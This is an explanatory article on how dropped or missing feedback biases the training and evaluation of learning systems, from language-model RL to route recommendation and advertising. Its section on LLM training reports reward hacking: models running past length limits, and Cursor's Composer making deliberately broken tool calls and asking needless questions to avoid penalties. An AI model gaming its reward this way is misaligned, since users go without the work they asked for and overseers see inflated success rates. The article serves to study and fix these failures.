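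Dropping the failures implicitly chooses a value for c. It gives the same result as recording each missing trip at the average time of the arrivals on its own route, which is 10 minutes on A and 14 on B. A failure on A then counts as a shorter trip than an average success on B.

The rule also favours anything that makes slow visitors give up. Suppose 100 of A's 600 arrivals took 15 minutes each. If a confusing sign made those 100 people turn back, A's average would fall from 10 minutes to 9, even though the other 500 arrived no sooner.

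Suppose the guide now learns from this rule. With traffic split evenly, the reported travel time is about 12.5 minutes, and 77.5% of trips end in a recorded arrival. Moving everyone to A cuts the reported time by 20%, to 10 minutes, but recorded arrivals fall to 60%. If the team's weekly chart shows only travel time, the update looks like a success.

### Answers that run out of room

Researchers can measure a version of this problem in language-model training, because they know the right answers. In a common method, a model writes several answers to each mathematics problem and a program checks the final result. An answer that reaches the maximum length has no result to check, so the trainers can either count it as wrong or drop it.

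The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares these choices on a model with 7 billion parameters and a limit of about 8,000 tokens. In another of the team's runs with that limit, around 40% of answers ran out of room at the start of training. The team splits the objective for each problem into two factors:

overall accuracy = share of answers that finish × accuracy among finished answers

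When the team dropped all cut-off answers, accuracy among finished answers rose, as intended, but the share of cut-off answers rose steadily too, and overall accuracy fell. The team describes this as apparent reward hacking. In a later test with room for 32,000 tokens, where answers seldom run out of space, dropping cut-off answers showed no advantage over counting them as wrong, so it had not made the model better at mathematics.

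Counting answers cut off at the token limit as wrong shortened the average answer from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, with comparable accuracy when the limit was high. In the first 100 steps of that run, overall accuracy rose mainly because more answers finished, while accuracy among finished answers fell sharply. Someone watching only the finished answers would have thought training was going badly.

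Still, there are reasons to drop attempts that are cut off for running over the length limit. *DAPO* (2025) points out that penalising them can punish sound reasoning merely for being long. Tests of dropping them have given mixed results. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that penalising cut-off answers adds a lot of noise to training, but worked better than dropping them in the final stage, when the limit was 32,000 tokens. *Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that dropping them made answers to short and medium tasks clearer and more accurate but did little for long ones. Cursor says in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) that it saw no benefit from dropping them in small trials and kept them in training.

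The studies agree more about behaviour than about final scores. In *Tricks or Traps?*, models with a 20,000-token limit tended to write longer answers when training ignored those cut off at the limit. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) saw answers lengthen faster as they dropped a larger share of the cut-off answers from training. In their coding experiments, performance rose quickly and then fell rapidly when they dropped every cut-off answer. They got better results by keeping all the cut-off answers that had got stuck repeating themselves and dropping a random portion of the rest. This avoids penalising some good answers that were merely long, but still gives the model an incentive to finish.

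Dropping failed attempts seems safer when the policy has little influence over which ones go missing. The guide has little influence over a visitor's battery, but a language model determines the length of its answers.

### Composer's broken tool calls

Cursor ran into this problem with real customers. Its coding model, Composer, makes tool calls, which are structured commands to do things like read a file or run a program in the terminal. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained invalid calls, meaning calls in the wrong format. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never earned a negative reward.

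Some illustrative numbers, which are not Cursor's, show the incentive. Let a success earn +1 and a failure −1. If the model has a 20% chance of success, trying is worth

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

A discarded attempt counts for 0, which is better than the score for a failed one. With these rewards, a system earns more on average by making a broken call than by attempting a task when its chance of success is below 50%.

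Ordinary training could produce the broken calls without any plan, although Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. Each failed attempt makes the model less likely to try that kind of task the same way again. The probabilities of its possible outputs must add up to 1, so everything else becomes a little more likely, including a broken call. Because the broken calls never reach the training data, nothing makes them less likely again.

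Discarding failed attempts can make a model's success rate rise when the model is actually solving fewer tasks. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and solves 90% of the 60 easy ones and 20% of the 40 hard ones, for a total of 54 + 8 = 62. If it breaks its tool call on every hard task and the team discards those attempts, it solves 54 of the remaining 60. The reported success rate rises from 62% to 90%, while eight more users go without a solution.

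Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call gets a reward of −1 in the illustration, even an attempt with a 20% chance of success is a better choice, because its expected reward is −0.6. The fix was simple because users never want a broken call, so the team could penalise every one without discouraging anything useful.

The penalty also has to reach the right step. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a single bad call has very little effect on the final reward in a long task, where the model may make hundreds of calls. For this newer model, Cursor added feedback at the point of the error. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training system inserts a hint there, such as a list of the available tools, and measures how the hint changes the model's probabilities for that step. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities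 without the hint.

A score of zero for holding back can also be the right choice. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified reward for Tab, the model that suggests edits while a programmer types. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion is worth

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

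The model should therefore make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The team wanted this because bad suggestions distract programmers, who can keep typing if they see no suggestion. Someone who asks Composer to fix a bug and gets a broken command has lost time and still has the bug.

Tab's results also show how to check an average that leaves out some cases. The new model's acceptance rate was 28% higher, but a model can raise that rate by suggesting almost nothing, and this one made 21% fewer suggestions. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests was unchanged, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mostly stopped making suggestions they would have rejected.

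### Asking questions to avoid risky edits

Composer's other way of avoiding penalties was harder to fix. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues wanted the model to ask about ambiguous requests, but a quirk in the reward favoured more questions no matter how many it already asked. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits fell steeply. The team noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but has not published the new formula.

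It is harder to set the right penalty for a question than for a broken call, because a question is sometimes the best response. Consider two hypothetical requests where an immediate edit has a 20% chance of success, for an expected reward of −0.6. In the first, the user wants a different date format but doesn't say which. Asking would raise the edit's chance of success to 80% and its expected reward to 0.6, or 0.5 after subtracting 0.1 for the interruption. The second request is clear but difficult, so asking wouldn't improve the chance of success and would lower the expected reward to −0.7.

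The model should ask about the date format and attempt the difficult task. No fixed score for questions can produce both choices, because the value of a question depends on what the user's reply makes possible. If questions score 0, which is better than −0.6, the model asks in both cases, and if they score −0.8, which is worse, it never asks.

One solution is to score the whole exchange, from the request through the question to the final edit. The reward then arrives later, and if the user never replies, the episode has no edit to judge. They may have lost patience, or the question may have helped them find the mistake themselves.

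Cursor also tests the two tendencies separately. One set of tests checks how the model handles ambiguous prompts, and another contains questions it should answer without changing the code. Ambiguity is common enough in real work that banning clarifying questions would be harmful. In the company's main benchmark, drawn from its own engineers' sessions, the median request is 390 characters long, compared with medians of 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks in its comparison.

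### Learning routes from completed trips

A team at Google also decided which attempts to keep, on a much larger scale. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how the team learned people's route preferences from their navigation trips. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward.

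If drivers keep choosing a 12-minute main road over a 10-minute lane, the lane presumably has some drawback that they would give up two minutes to avoid. The model assigns a penalty to every stretch of road, based on features such as predicted travel time, distance, surface and speed limit. It compares the routes with the lowest penalties to the routes people drove. Training then lowers the penalty for roads that drivers used more than the model predicted and raises it for roads they used less. When someone asks for directions, the system can return the route with the lowest total penalty.

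The team trained on 110 million routes and compared the result with a system that picked the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving, the share of routes that exactly matched what the person drove rose from about 43% to 50% worldwide, a reported relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, it rose from about 45% to 56% in nine metropolitan areas, a relative gain of 24.1%.

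Some of the improvement came from correcting for errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because it had a gate, so the old system sent people on a long, narrow detour. The gate was never closed and drivers went through it, so the model learned to favour that stretch of road without anyone having to report the error.

Before training, the team removed trips that contained loops, had poor GPS or were unusually long. This was sensible because the method assumes that people prefer the roads they drive on. That assumption fails when a courier circles the block or a GPS signal jumps between parallel streets. For further cleaning, the team relied on experts with at least five years' experience of curating route data.

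But people who are lost also drive in loops and take unusually long. Suppose 1,000 drivers follow the app through a badly signposted junction and 100 of them take the wrong exit and circle back. The filter removes those 100 trips, leaving 900 clean ones, and the junction looks no more confusing than any other. Poor GPS may hide failures too, because signals tend to be weak in tunnels and between tall buildings, where directions are also hard to follow.

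The paper doesn't report how many trips the filters removed or why those drivers had looped, so lost drivers may have been a tiny fraction. The training and evaluation routes came from the same filtered collection, so the gains of 15.9% and 24.1% apply to trips that passed the filter. The model of a trip also has no way to represent giving up, since every route ends at its destination.

Putting the lost drivers back into the training set would make things worse, because the method would treat their wandering as a preference and score the roads they circled more highly. It would be better to leave them out of the preference training but count them at each junction as a separate measure of how often the directions fail.

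The team acknowledges that even after considerable cleaning, the model will learn some things that don't reflect what users want. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) argue more broadly in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that a model can match people's paths without recovering their preferences. They warn that a flexible learned reward can absorb selection and observation errors. A road may look unpopular because drivers dislike it, or because the filter removes many of the trips that use it.

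### Why drivers leave a suggested route

In *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers*, Samson and Sumi (2019) looked closely at the kind of event a filter might remove. They followed 17 drivers, mostly in the Philippines and Japan, who recorded 65 trips with dashboard cameras and captured the screens of their navigation apps. The drivers left the suggested route 153 times, and the researchers later showed them clips of those moments and asked what had happened.

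Most departures were deliberate. In 94% of cases, the driver had a practical reason, such as avoiding a toll that seemed unnecessary or a route that looked roundabout. In 34%, one reason was something the driver saw on the road: a blocked street, traffic that didn't match the app, or a full car park near the destination. In 27%, the road seemed unsuitable for driving, often because it was narrow, crowded or badly lit. The figures overlap because drivers gave more than one reason for about half of their departures.

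Drivers also missed turns, though Samson and Sumi don't say how many. One driver heard an instruction to turn right in 100 metres and found four corners close together. Another had to turn left because the app hadn't told her to change lanes in time. These are failures of the guidance, but a GPS trace alone may not distinguish these drivers from one looking for a parking space.

Trips on which drivers left the app's suggested route one to four times took about a minute longer than that route, on average. The eight trips with more than five departures took nearly 15 minutes longer. A filter for unusually long trips would be most likely to remove trips like those eight, where drivers departed from the guidance most often. The study had only 17 drivers, too few to estimate how often this happens across a service like Google Maps, but it shows that loops and long trips have causes a map company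 would want to know.

Some later research uses drivers' departures from a route as training data. In *Personalized Route Recommendation Based on User Habits for Vehicle Navigation* (2024), Huang, Jin and colleagues used about 290,000 trips by 10,000 drivers in Chinese cities. They measured the share of each trip's distance driven off a given route. This share averaged 39% when the system recommended the fastest route, and 30% with a model trained on past departures, route features and each driver's habits.

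Huang and colleagues interpret a high figure as a sign of dissatisfaction with the recommendation. That is reasonable when someone leaves the route to avoid a dark alley, but a driver who goes round the block because the car park is full may have been happy with the route. *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) uses a simpler label, 1 if the traveller followed the route and 0 if not, and learns the probability of compliance from both outcomes. This keeps the refusals in the data, but again not the reasons for them.

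Even when a traveller takes the recommended route, the system may learn little. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) models travellers who take a familiar default route when they reject the advice. If the recommendation is the same as the default, they take that route either way, and the system learns nothing about whether they follow advice. WebWatcher's log had the same weakness when people clicked highlighted links they would have clicked anyway.

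### A logging procedure

A team can avoid most of these problems by separating the log from the training set. The log should contain every attempt, including those the team has good reason not to train on. For the guide, the procedure could look like this:

1. Open a record when the request arrives. The server should do this before it sends a route, because a phone that dies or an app that crashes may never upload its own log. The record needs the time, the request, the version of the policy and the route it chose.
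2. Require an ending for every record. It might be an arrival, a cancellation, a departure from the route or a software error. If a record is still open after two hours, say, the server closes it as a silent episode.
3. Count every exclusion by cause. A filter for loops or poor GPS should mark the record and give the reason, without deleting it. The team can then count the exclusions for each cause, route and policy version.
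4. Compare these counts before and after each update. Look at the share of requests as well as the total, since a busy week will raise every count.

The number of requests should equal the number of recorded outcomes. In the guide's case, 2,000 requests should match 1,550 recorded arrivals plus 450 other endings. If the server opened 2,100 records but the training program can find only 2,000, some part of the system is losing attempts before anyone has decided to exclude them.

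Comparing results before and after an update would show that the guide's improvement is false. When all traffic moves to route A, the share of requests with no recorded arrival rises from 22.5% to 40%. Anyone who sees this increase beside the shorter travel time will at least ask what happened to the missing visitors.

Breaking the counts down matters because a small total can hide a local problem. If the loop filter removes 2% of trips across a city but 10% of those through one junction, somebody should look at the junction. But a cause that removes the same share of trips from both of the guide's routes will probably not affect their ranking, if the removed trips would have turned out similarly on each route.

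A rise in exclusions doesn't prove that the policy is gaming the reward, because a phone operating system update might interrupt location tracking for everyone. An A/B test can separate the two causes, and the team should decide in advance how large a difference in exclusions will stop a release.

Counting exclusions would have caught Composer's broken calls, because many discarded examples would have shared a single cause. It would have missed the clarifying questions, which were valid responses that no filter removed. To catch those, the log needs a separate outcome for requests where the model asked a question and never made an edit. Some requests will always end this way, but if their share grew after each update, that would be a reason to read the conversations and check whether the questions were necessary.

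## Working out what missing feedback means

Even a complete log doesn't reveal whether the 400 silent visitors on route A reached the museum. To learn anything from them, the guide's team has to know why their arrivals are missing. Sometimes a person has finished and said nothing, and sometimes the result has not come yet. If the guide never suggests a route, nobody has the chance to give feedback on it at all. Counting a missing result as a failure causes an error in all of these cases, but so does leaving it out:

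| Why the result is missing | Error from counting it as a failure | Error from leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| The user said nothing | Satisfied people who didn't respond count against the system | If the log records only successes, every option seems to succeed |
| The result has not come yet | Slow successes count as failures, so slow options look worse than they are | Quick successes dominate the newest data |
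| The system never offered the option | An untried option looks like a bad one | The option has no data, so the system keeps passing over it |

The remedy depends on why the feedback is missing. Waiting brings in late results, but it doesn't get feedback from users who don't volunteer it. Neither waiting nor asking can produce evidence about an option nobody has tried.

### Users who say nothing

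A person who copies a chatbot's answer probably found it useful, but one who doesn't may have been either satisfied or annoyed. Researchers call learning from such data *positive-unlabelled learning*, because some cases are positive, many have no label, and none are certain negatives. When Meta trained P[Love], it labelled every response without a heart as 0, which is fine for predicting hearts but would be wrong for predicting satisfaction.

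Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe a recorded copy as the product of two hidden facts:

Y = Y\* × T

Y\* is 1 if the response satisfied the user and 0 if it didn't. T is 1 if the user would act on being satisfied, here by copying the response, and 0 otherwise. The log contains only Y, which is 1 only when both Y\* and T are 1. Willingness to copy depends on the situation. People often copy a good factual answer into a document, but they rarely copy a line of casual conversation, even if they liked it.

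Every response therefore belongs to one of four groups, three of which look the same in the log. The last two columns below show 100 responses from each of two hypothetical chatbots. Chatbot 1 satisfies 60% of its users, and 20% are willing to copy. Chatbot 2 satisfies 24% of its users, and 50% are willing to copy.

| Group | Y\* | T | Y | Chatbot 1 | Chatbot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, willing to copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
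| Dissatisfied, willing to copy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 38 |
| Satisfied, not willing to copy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 48 | 12 |
| Dissatisfied, not willing to copy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 38 |

To estimate the groups, Wang and colleagues train two small networks on top of a language model whose own weights stay fixed. One network estimates p, the chance that a response satisfied the user, and the other estimates t, the chance that the user was willing to copy. A copied response must belong to the first group. If nobody copied the response, the chance that it satisfied the user anyway is

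p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

The numerator is the probability that a user is satisfied but doesn't copy the answer, and the denominator is the probability that a user doesn't copy it, whatever the reason. For the two dissatisfied groups, the numerator becomes (1 − p)t or (1 − p)(1 − t). With chatbot 1's figures, the probability that an uncopied answer satisfied the user is 0.48/0.88, or about 55%.

The method uses this probability as a partial label. When it updates the satisfaction network, it counts the uncopied answer as 55% success and 45% failure. It updates the willingness network in the same way, recalculates the groups with the new estimates, and repeats.

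Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the objective they would have if they knew every user's real preference. The proof requires the estimated group probabilities to equal the true ones. The formulas also assume that satisfaction and willingness to copy are independent for a given prompt and response. This assumption could easily fail, since someone in a hurry may be both harder to please and less inclined to copy.

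The condition is hard to meet, because the true group probabilities are what the method is trying to find. Users copy 12 of every 100 responses from each hypothetical chatbot, so the two chatbots' logs could be identical. But uncopied answers satisfied the user 55% of the time with chatbot 1 and only 14% with chatbot 2.

If the networks can't distinguish between the responses, more training on the same log can't show which satisfaction rate is right. If the method starts with chatbot 1's figures, the 12 copies and the 48 expected silent successes add up to 60 out of 100, so the update leaves satisfaction at 60%. If it starts with chatbot 2's figures, satisfaction stays at 24%. Swapping p and t doesn't change the fit either, so 20% satisfied with 60% willing to copy fits the data equally well. Variation among real prompts can narrow down the possibilities, but only with assumptions about how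 satisfaction and willingness to copy differ from one prompt to another.

This limit is well known. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey, explains that the share of positives can't be identified from such data alone, because missing labels could mean either that positives are rare or that few of them get labelled. One of the extra assumptions it lists is an *anchor set*, a part of the data that contains only positives. If a chatbot team knew of a kind of answer that satisfied everybody, and users copied 20% of those answers, it could assume that satisfied users copy 20% of answers in general. Satisfaction would then be 0.12/0.2 = 60%. This works only if people are equally willing to copy good answers of other kinds.

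The team could also ask 100 randomly chosen users who hadn't copied their answer whether they were satisfied. About 55 would say yes for chatbot 1 and about 14 for chatbot 2, a difference large enough to tell the two chatbots apart.

Wang and colleagues tested their method, ImplicitRM, on three public datasets that contain explicit ratings, so they had to simulate the missing feedback. They divided the ratings into good and bad, kept a positive label on some of the good responses, and treated all the others as unlabelled. The ratings in the test data stayed complete. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain:

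| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counted as failure | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Best competing method | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Most of the gain comes from not counting silence as failure. Several older methods don't count it that way either, and ImplicitRM beats the best of them by 0.03 to 0.05. The gain is larger when more people stay silent. When only 10% of the good responses in UltraFeedback had a positive label, ImplicitRM's R² was about 0.65 higher than that of a model that counted silence as failure. When 90% had one, it was about 0.10 higher.

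The better reward model also led to a better policy. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to handle harmful requests safely, using each of several reward models in turn. On the HarmBench safety test, the model scored 0.926 when trained with ImplicitRM, 0.906 with the best competitor, and 0.838 with the reward model that counted missing feedback as failure.

The simulated users were much simpler than real ones. Their chance of acting depended on whether the response was good, and the researchers then added or removed positive labels at random to reach the feedback rate they wanted. The published procedure doesn't make users copy factual answers more often than conversation, although that contrast motivates the model. The simulated users also never copied a bad answer by mistake, a problem that Wang and colleagues leave for later work. The results are encouraging, but a team with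 a real log should ask some of its silent users what they thought of the responses before trusting the estimated groups.

### Results that have not come yet

A visitor who has given no feedback fifteen minutes after setting off may still be walking. Researchers in online advertising have studied this kind of delay for years, because a purchase can follow a click by weeks. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that in one dataset from the advertising company Criteo, a little over 58.7% of conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wanted) came on the first day, and the rest were spread over a long period. A company that waits 30 days for complete results trains on stale data, but if it counts each pending click as a failure, many of its labels are wrong.

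Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, deals with this by modelling the delay separately from the chance of success. Let p be the chance that a trip will eventually arrive, m the mean delay of the trips that do, and e the time since the start. Then

chance of no result by time e = 1 − p + p × exp(−e/m)

The 1 − p covers trips that will never arrive. The rest covers trips that will arrive but haven't yet, and it shrinks as time passes. Dividing it by the whole gives the chance that an unfinished trip will still arrive. With p = 0.8 and m = 15 minutes:

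| Minutes since the start | Trips with no arrival yet | Chance that such a trip will still arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 15 | 49% | 60% |
| 30 | 31% | 35% |
| 60 | 21% | 7% |

A team that counted every trip still unfinished after 15 minutes as a failure would put the arrival rate at 51% instead of 80%. If it left those trips out, it would get 100%. Under Chapelle's model, a case without a result has little influence at first and gradually comes to count as a failure.

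The formula assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution, in which arrivals are most frequent in the first minute, and this is unrealistic for a ten-minute walk. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, also work out a version with the Weibull distribution, which can put the peak later. They consider Chapelle's fitting procedure too slow for constant updating, so they propose first fitting the simple model that counts pending cases as failures, then correcting the result for the share of eventual successes that should have come in by now. In the example, 63% of eventual arrivals come within 15 minutes, so the apparent rate of 51% becomes 0.51/0.63, or about 80%. The correction depends on a good estimate of the delay, which is hard to get while most results are still pending.

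After a short wait, you can't tell whether a result is rare or just slow to arrive. Suppose 40% of trips on a new route have arrived after 15 minutes. That could be half of the 80% that will eventually arrive, or four-fifths of only 50%. As with the copied answers, the logged figure is the product of two unknown numbers, which here are the share of trips that will ever arrive and the fraction of those that have arrived so far. In this case, though, waiting longer helps, because late arrivals show how long the delays might be.

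*TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes an advertising system at Kuaishou, the short-video company. The system checks each click once, after an hour by default, and uses what has happened by then to learn how likely a conversion is. It uses conversions that come later, up to 30 days after the click, only to learn about delays.

The system also has to allow for changes in traffic. If an advertiser's launch drew many clicks three weeks ago, many of today's conversions will have three-week delays, even though the typical customer is no slower than before. The system therefore compares the number of conversions at each delay with the number it expected from clicks of that age.

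On Criteo's data, Chapelle's model closed 17.5% of the gap in ranking accuracy between a model that counted pending clicks as failures and one trained on the final results. TWICE closed 81.8%. In an eight-day A/B test, TWICE produced 2.06% more conversions than the company's previous model. Li and colleagues waited until the 30-day window had passed before counting conversions, so that the test didn't also treat pending clicks as failures.

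Recorded successes can also be reversed. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies purchases on the Chinese shopping app Taobao, where a sale may end in a refund. A longer wait records more purchases, but refunds then cancel some of them. Safari and colleagues assume that successes are never reversed. Luo and colleagues compared a model that predicted lasting purchases directly with one that predicted the purchase first and then the refund. The two ranked items almost equally well, but the direct model predicted 24% more lasting purchases than occurred, and the two-step model only 4% more. A coding assistant has the same problem when a programmer keeps an edit and deletes it later that day.

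Delay is the easier problem for the guide. According to the figures in the table, a trip still open after two hours, when the server closes its record, has only about a 0.1% chance of arriving later. Almost none of the 400 silent trips on route A can still be under way, so delay doesn't explain them.

### Options that some people never see

Suppose the guide adds a route C, which has a flight of steps. It suggests C to 90% of visitors without luggage but only 10% of those with luggage. In one week, 1,000 people use the guide, half of them with luggage:

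| | Visitors | Suggested C | Arrived by C | Weight of each arrival | Weighted arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With luggage | 500 | 50 | 30 | 1/0.1 = 10 | 300 |
| Without luggage | 500 | 450 | 405 | 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 | 450 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 435 | | 750 |

Of the 500 people who took C, 87% arrived. This figure is too high for visitors in general, because few of the 500 had luggage. *Inverse propensity weighting* corrects it by dividing each result by its propensity, here the probability that the guide would suggest C to that kind of visitor. Each arrival with luggage then counts as ten, and the estimate for all visitors falls to 750/1,000, or 75%.

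Raja and Vats (2025), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, give the general formula for estimating how a new policy would do from an old policy's log:

estimated reward = (1/n) × Σ (π / b) × r

The sum runs over all n logged cases, r is the reward in each, and b and π are the probabilities that the old and new policies would choose the logged option. In the example, the new policy always suggests C, so π is 1 for trips on C and 0 for the rest.

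Small propensities make the estimate noisy. If there had happened to be 34 arrivals with luggage instead of 30, the estimate for C would have been 79%. If the guide had suggested C to only 1% of people with luggage, a single arrival among them would have moved the estimate by ten percentage points.

Large catalogues make very small propensities common. In one of Raja and Vats's simulations, the system made 5,000 recommendations from 200 items, strongly favouring the popular ones. By their formula, the most popular item would be shown about 125 times and the least popular less than once. One remedy they test, the *self-normalised* version, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases, which makes it less noisy but slightly biased.

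Weighting fails altogether when a propensity is zero. If the guide never suggested C to anyone with luggage, there would be no results to weight. The plain formula would give 45%, as if everybody with luggage had failed to arrive, and the self-normalised version would give 90%, as if they had done as well as everyone else.

One way to fill in missing feedback is to infer it from customers who did get the offer. Rajpal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Before Sampling*, do this with sales data from a business with nine products. They count a customer who got an offer and didn't buy within 30 days as a refusal, and one who never got the offer as unknown. Their method looks for patterns, such as a low account balance combined with low direct deposits, among customers who got the offer but rarely bought. It then marks customers who fit the pattern but never got the offer as likely refusals.

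The team checked such predictions against real offers it had set aside, and 94.9% were correct. But the check could cover only customers who had received an offer, and the company may have had a reason for choosing them.

Weighting for what the system showed doesn't correct for results that the log failed to record. If the log recorded only 80% of arrivals on route C, the weighted estimate would be 60% instead of 75%. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards*, Takahashi, Maru and Shoji (2025) therefore divide by both the probability that the system showed the option and the probability that the log recorded the result. In their simulation, using the true recording probabilities removed the bias but made the estimates very noisy. Rough averages of those probabilities worked best. When results were missing most unevenly, they cut the squared error by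 88.4% compared with correcting for exposure alone.

Propensities estimated from a log can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Li (2026), in *PUID*, points out that weighting stays biased if something missing from the data, such as a user's salary, affects both what people see and how they respond. Developers can try to set bounds on the hidden influence, or collect data from random trials. The guide chooses the suggestion itself, so it can log the exact probability instead of estimating it, but hidden factors can still affect who follows the suggestion.

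### Recommendations that confirm themselves

If the guide sends everyone along A, as it would after dropping the silent trips, B has a propensity of zero and its average stays at the old 14 minutes. The thousand new trips on A each week make the choice look better supported, but there are no new trips on B to compare them with.

Choosing a small share of suggestions at random prevents this. If the guide sends a random 5% of its 1,000 weekly visitors along B, it gets data on 50 trips there in a week. With a recorded arrival rate near 95%, 50 trips are enough to measure B's rate to within about six percentage points and distinguish it from A's 60%.

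If B is five minutes worse, visitors lose an average of 15 seconds each to the experiment. If B is five minutes better, the guide can save nearly everyone five minutes from the following week. With a random share of 1%, the average loss would be only three seconds per visitor, but collecting the same 50 trips would take five weeks.

The random share should include only routes that the team would be willing to recommend, so that nobody is sent down an unlit alley for the sake of better data. Random suggestions don't solve the problem of missing feedback, because some of the 50 new trips will also have no recorded arrival.

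Car navigation shows how suggestions can concentrate on a few options. In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome. They took routes from services such as Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom, and raised the share of drivers who followed them from 0% to 100%. They measured diversity by counting the stretches of road that at least one car used.

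Diversity changed little when few drivers used a service, and even rose by up to 1%. When every driver followed the same service in heavy traffic, diversity fell by 12% to 14% in Florence, 4% to 7% in Milan and 10% to 14% in Rome, probably because a service suggests similar routes for similar requests.

Some of the fall comes from how Cornacchia and colleagues set up the comparison. To imitate drivers who know the city imperfectly, they varied the routes of those without navigation by multiplying the expected travel time on each road by a random number between 1 and 5. Replacing these varied routes with a service's standard ones will leave some roads empty. However, the researchers found the same pattern when they changed the upper limit to 3 or 7.

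Concentration isn't necessarily bad for the city. In Milan, full adoption of Google Maps or TomTom cut carbon dioxide emissions by 19% to 22% in heavy traffic, although high adoption of Bing Maps in Rome increased them by up to 9%.

The simulated services did not learn from the traffic they caused, so the study doesn't demonstrate a self-confirming loop. Cornacchia and colleagues expect such a loop to make the concentration worse. This is plausible for a service that estimates speeds from its own users' phones, since an empty road supplies no new speeds. Drivers who ignore the app would still supply some evidence, as would any other traffic data.

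### Auditing the silent trips

The guide's first log still has 450 silent trips, 400 on route A and 50 on route B. The most direct way to interpret them is to find out how some of them ended. The team could message the visitors, or check ticket sales if they had agreed to that. Suppose it checks 100 of A's silent trips at random and finds that 25 ended at the museum. B has few enough that the team checks all 50, and finds that 30 ended there.

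| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded arrivals | 600 | 950 |
| Silent trips that arrived | 25% of 400 = 100 | 30 |
| Total arrivals out of 1,000 | 700 | 980 |
| Arrival rate | 70% | 98% |
| Average cost if a non-arrival costs 40 minutes | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19 | 0.98 × 14 + 0.02 × 40 = 14.5 |

The calculation assumes that silent arrivals took as long as recorded ones on the same route. When the team counted every silent trip as a non-arrival, the averages were 22 and 15.3 minutes. The audit narrows the gap from 6.7 minutes to 4.5, but B remains better. The routes now tie when the penalty for a non-arrival is 24 minutes, up from about 21. A team that sets the penalty at 22 minutes would have recommended B before the audit and A after it.

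The figure for A has a margin of error because it comes from a sample of 100 silent trips, 25 of which were arrivals. The true share of arrivals among all 400 silent trips is probably between 18% and 32%. That puts A's arrival rate between 67% and 73% and its average loss between about 18 and 20 minutes, still well above B's. The tie could then come at about 23 to 26 minutes.

Some visitors may not reply to an audit either. If only 80 of the 100 visitors on A had replied, and 25 of them said they had arrived, the number of arrivals in the sample could be anywhere from 25 to 45, depending on the other 20. With 45 arrivals, A's arrival rate would be 78% and A would average 16.6 minutes per visitor, still more than B. Collecting the missing replies matters more when the two options are closer together.

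The audit also shows that the log recorded 600 of the 700 arrivals on route A, or 86%, and 950 of the 980 on route B, or 97%. These recording rates are the guide's equivalent of the willingness to copy, and they may differ because A passes through a tunnel. The team can use them to interpret later logs. If the log shows a 63% arrival rate on A next month, the best estimate of the real rate is 0.63/0.86, or about 73%. The team should repeat the audit whenever an app or phone update might have changed the recording, and occasionally even without an obvious reason.

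If the team can't do an audit, it can at least calculate the best and worst cases. With the same travel times and a cost of 40 minutes for a non-arrival, the averages are:

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Every silent trip arrived | 10 | 14 |
| No silent trip arrived | 22 | 15.3 |

The ranges overlap, so the log alone isn't enough to rank the routes. B's range is narrow because few of its trips lack feedback. For the chatbots with a 12% copy rate, such bounds would be almost useless, since satisfaction could be anywhere from 12% to 100%.

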